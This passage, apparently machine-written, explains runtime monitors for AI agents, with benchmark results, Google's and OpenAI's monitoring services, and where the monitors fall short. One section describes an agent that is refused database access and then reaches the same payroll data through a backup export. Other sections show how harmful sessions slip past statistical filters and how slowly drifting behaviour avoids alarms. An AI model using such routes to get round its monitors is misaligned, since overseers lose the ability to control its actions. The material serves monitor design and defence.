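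The false-alarm rate was almost eight times higher on AgentDojo than on SafetyDrift. This kind of failure is expected when exchangeability does not hold, and here the thresholds came from one set of tasks while the agents then worked on others. The low rate on SafetyDrift is uncertain, since the percentages suggest only about 27 runs of each kind, with one miss and one false alarm.

On AgentDojo, AgentDoG 1.5, a language model trained to judge agents' actions, caught 76.6 percent of unsafe runs, almost the same share as DreamGuard, with fewer false alarms (19.6 percent). DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per check, while AgentDoG 1.5 took more than a second and SafePred, the language-model predictor described earlier, took between 7 and 20 seconds. On SafetyDrift's runs, SafePred caught only 37 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 44 percent of the safe ones, far worse than its developers'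 own results on other benchmarks would suggest.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of DreamGuard to measure what each contributed. On ASSE-Security, a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one caught about the same share of unsafe runs, but the false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. Without the memory of earlier steps, the monitor caught every unsafe run but flagged 73.7 percent of the safe ones. Prediction and memory therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

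When connected to a working agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9 percent, so more than a quarter of the unsafe cases still got through. It kept 90.4 percent of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

DreamGuard learns both scores from labelled examples of harm, and nothing in the training makes them rise for states that the training data did not cover, so a "hold" does not mean that a state is unfamiliar. If the payroll database moves to a type of drive that was not in the training runs, DreamGuard may score the move as low risk and let it pass. To catch this case, the designers would have to add a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty and hold any action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

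### Monitors in use

Companies that run agents for real work combine novelty detection with other methods. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses agent logs on the company's platform in three layers. Simple statistical and machine-learning models scan all sessions for outliers. A reasoning model then examines the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. Where necessary, a third layer checks individual tool calls and their parameters.

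Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example from the service, which was then in private preview. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent keeps calling its listing tool, each time starting further down the catalogue, until it has retrieved everything. No call fails or breaks a rule. The statistical layer flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls, and the reasoning model identifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports a "critical" case of resource exhaustion with a probability of 95 percent and suggests limiting the user's access to the tool.

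The abstraction matters here, too. In a record of which activity follows which, "list" followed by "list" becomes familiar after the first few cases, so an automaton built from that record would accept the whole session. Google's system detects the session by counting calls. But an employee doing the annual stocktaking might produce the same calls, so the reasoning model needs information about who is asking and what they are allowed to do to distinguish the two.

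The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but it also cannot stop the action it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed set limits. This could interrupt the copying of a large catalogue, but not a single-step deletion.

The order of the layers saves money because the expensive model examines only outliers, but a harmful session with ordinary statistics never reaches that model. A company could check for such misses by having the model examine a random sample of unflagged sessions. If it sampled 200 and all were harmless, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of all unflagged sessions were harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would require a sample of about 3,000, again all harmless.

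Google also checks directly for known kinds of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that a separate service, Agent Threat Detection, looks for signs such as connections to known malicious addresses. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also lists, as signs of attack, searches for passwords and private keys and the use of programs that hide data inside other files. These detectors need no record of normal behaviour, so they would flag a search for private keys even if the agent did it every day.

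OpenAI monitors its own coding agents differently. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a language model reviews sessions after they end, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning. The model looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and people then review the suspicious cases. This method would catch Tuesday's export of customer addresses even if the agent had done it many times, but like Google's analysis, it reviews actions only after they happen.

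Of the methods in this section, only a few test whether something is unfamiliar:

| Monitor or layer | What it looks for | Test for novelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a run with a trace automaton | Pairs of steps that are not in the records | Yes |
| ProbGuard | A likely path to an unsafe state on the designers' list | No |
| SafetyDrift | A likely path to a violation | Only when no rule covers a tool or file |
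| DreamGuard | Learned signs of present or future harm | No |
| Google, statistical layer | Outliers among all sessions | Yes |
| Google, reasoning model | Misuse in the flagged sessions | No |
| Google, Agent Threat Detection | Known kinds of attack | No |
| OpenAI's session review | Conflict with the user's intent or company rules | No |

### An agent that tries another route

Agents sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. Suppose the file-server agent tries to open the database to check the payroll table for duplicate entries, and the monitor refuses. The agent then finds last month's payroll export in a backup folder and copies it to its own working folder. Neither step is unusual, because the monitor refuses several requests on an ordinary day and the agent routinely copies files.

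A novelty detector that recorded only "refusal, then a different command" would not help, because a well-behaved agent also responds this way. For example, if the agent may not delete the logs, compressing the videos is a good alternative.

To recognise the payroll copy, the detector would have to track:

- what the monitor refused and why, for as long as the task continues, including any other agents that work on it;
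- the information or effect behind the refused command, here the contents of the payroll table;
- the other places and commands that give access to the same information or produce the same effect.

With this information, the monitor could apply the original refusal to the exported copy, because the copy contains the data the refusal was meant to protect. The detector could also flag "access to refused data by another route" as a combination missing from its records, but the monitor would no longer need a novelty score. Applying the refusal would still work the tenth time an agent tried this, when the combination was no longer new.

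It is hard for the monitor to recognize that the export comes from the payroll table, because the file name may not reveal it. The monitor therefore has to trace where data came from, as Tether does. If it cannot tell where a file came from and the agent opens that file soon after a refusal, it should treat the connection as unknown and send the case for fresh reasoning.

### When the baseline moves

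An agent's normal behaviour can also change slowly as the company gains customers, employees ask for larger jobs, or an update makes the agent search more widely. Many detectors compare new behaviour with behaviour from a recent period, so that they do not keep raising alarms about changes that everyone has accepted.

Suppose the agent opens 100 customer files a day, and the number then grows by 1 percent a day. The monitor raises an alarm if the agent opens more than 1.5 times the average of the previous 30 days. Each day's count is only about 1.16 times that average, so the alarm never sounds. After a year, the agent opens almost 3,800 files a day. A monitor that kept the original baseline of 100 would raise an alarm after 41 days.

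If the growth is legitimate, a monitor with a fixed baseline will raise a false alarm every day until someone changes the baseline. ProbGuard uses a fixed model: Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect all the runs beforehand and do not update the probabilities while the agent is working. The model cannot drift along with the agent, but it becomes outdated when a new tool or backup program changes what usually happens next.

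The file server's monitor can keep both baselines. If the number of opened files is normal for the last month but far above the original level, the monitor should alert someone to investigate the increase. That person can approve a new baseline or restrict the agent, and the monitor should record the reason. Slow growth would then lead to an occasional review instead of a daily alarm.

The limits on protected variables should not change when either baseline does. If only the support team's 12 members may read the customer folder, a thirteenth reader from another department breaks the rule, even if the number of people with access has grown gradually.
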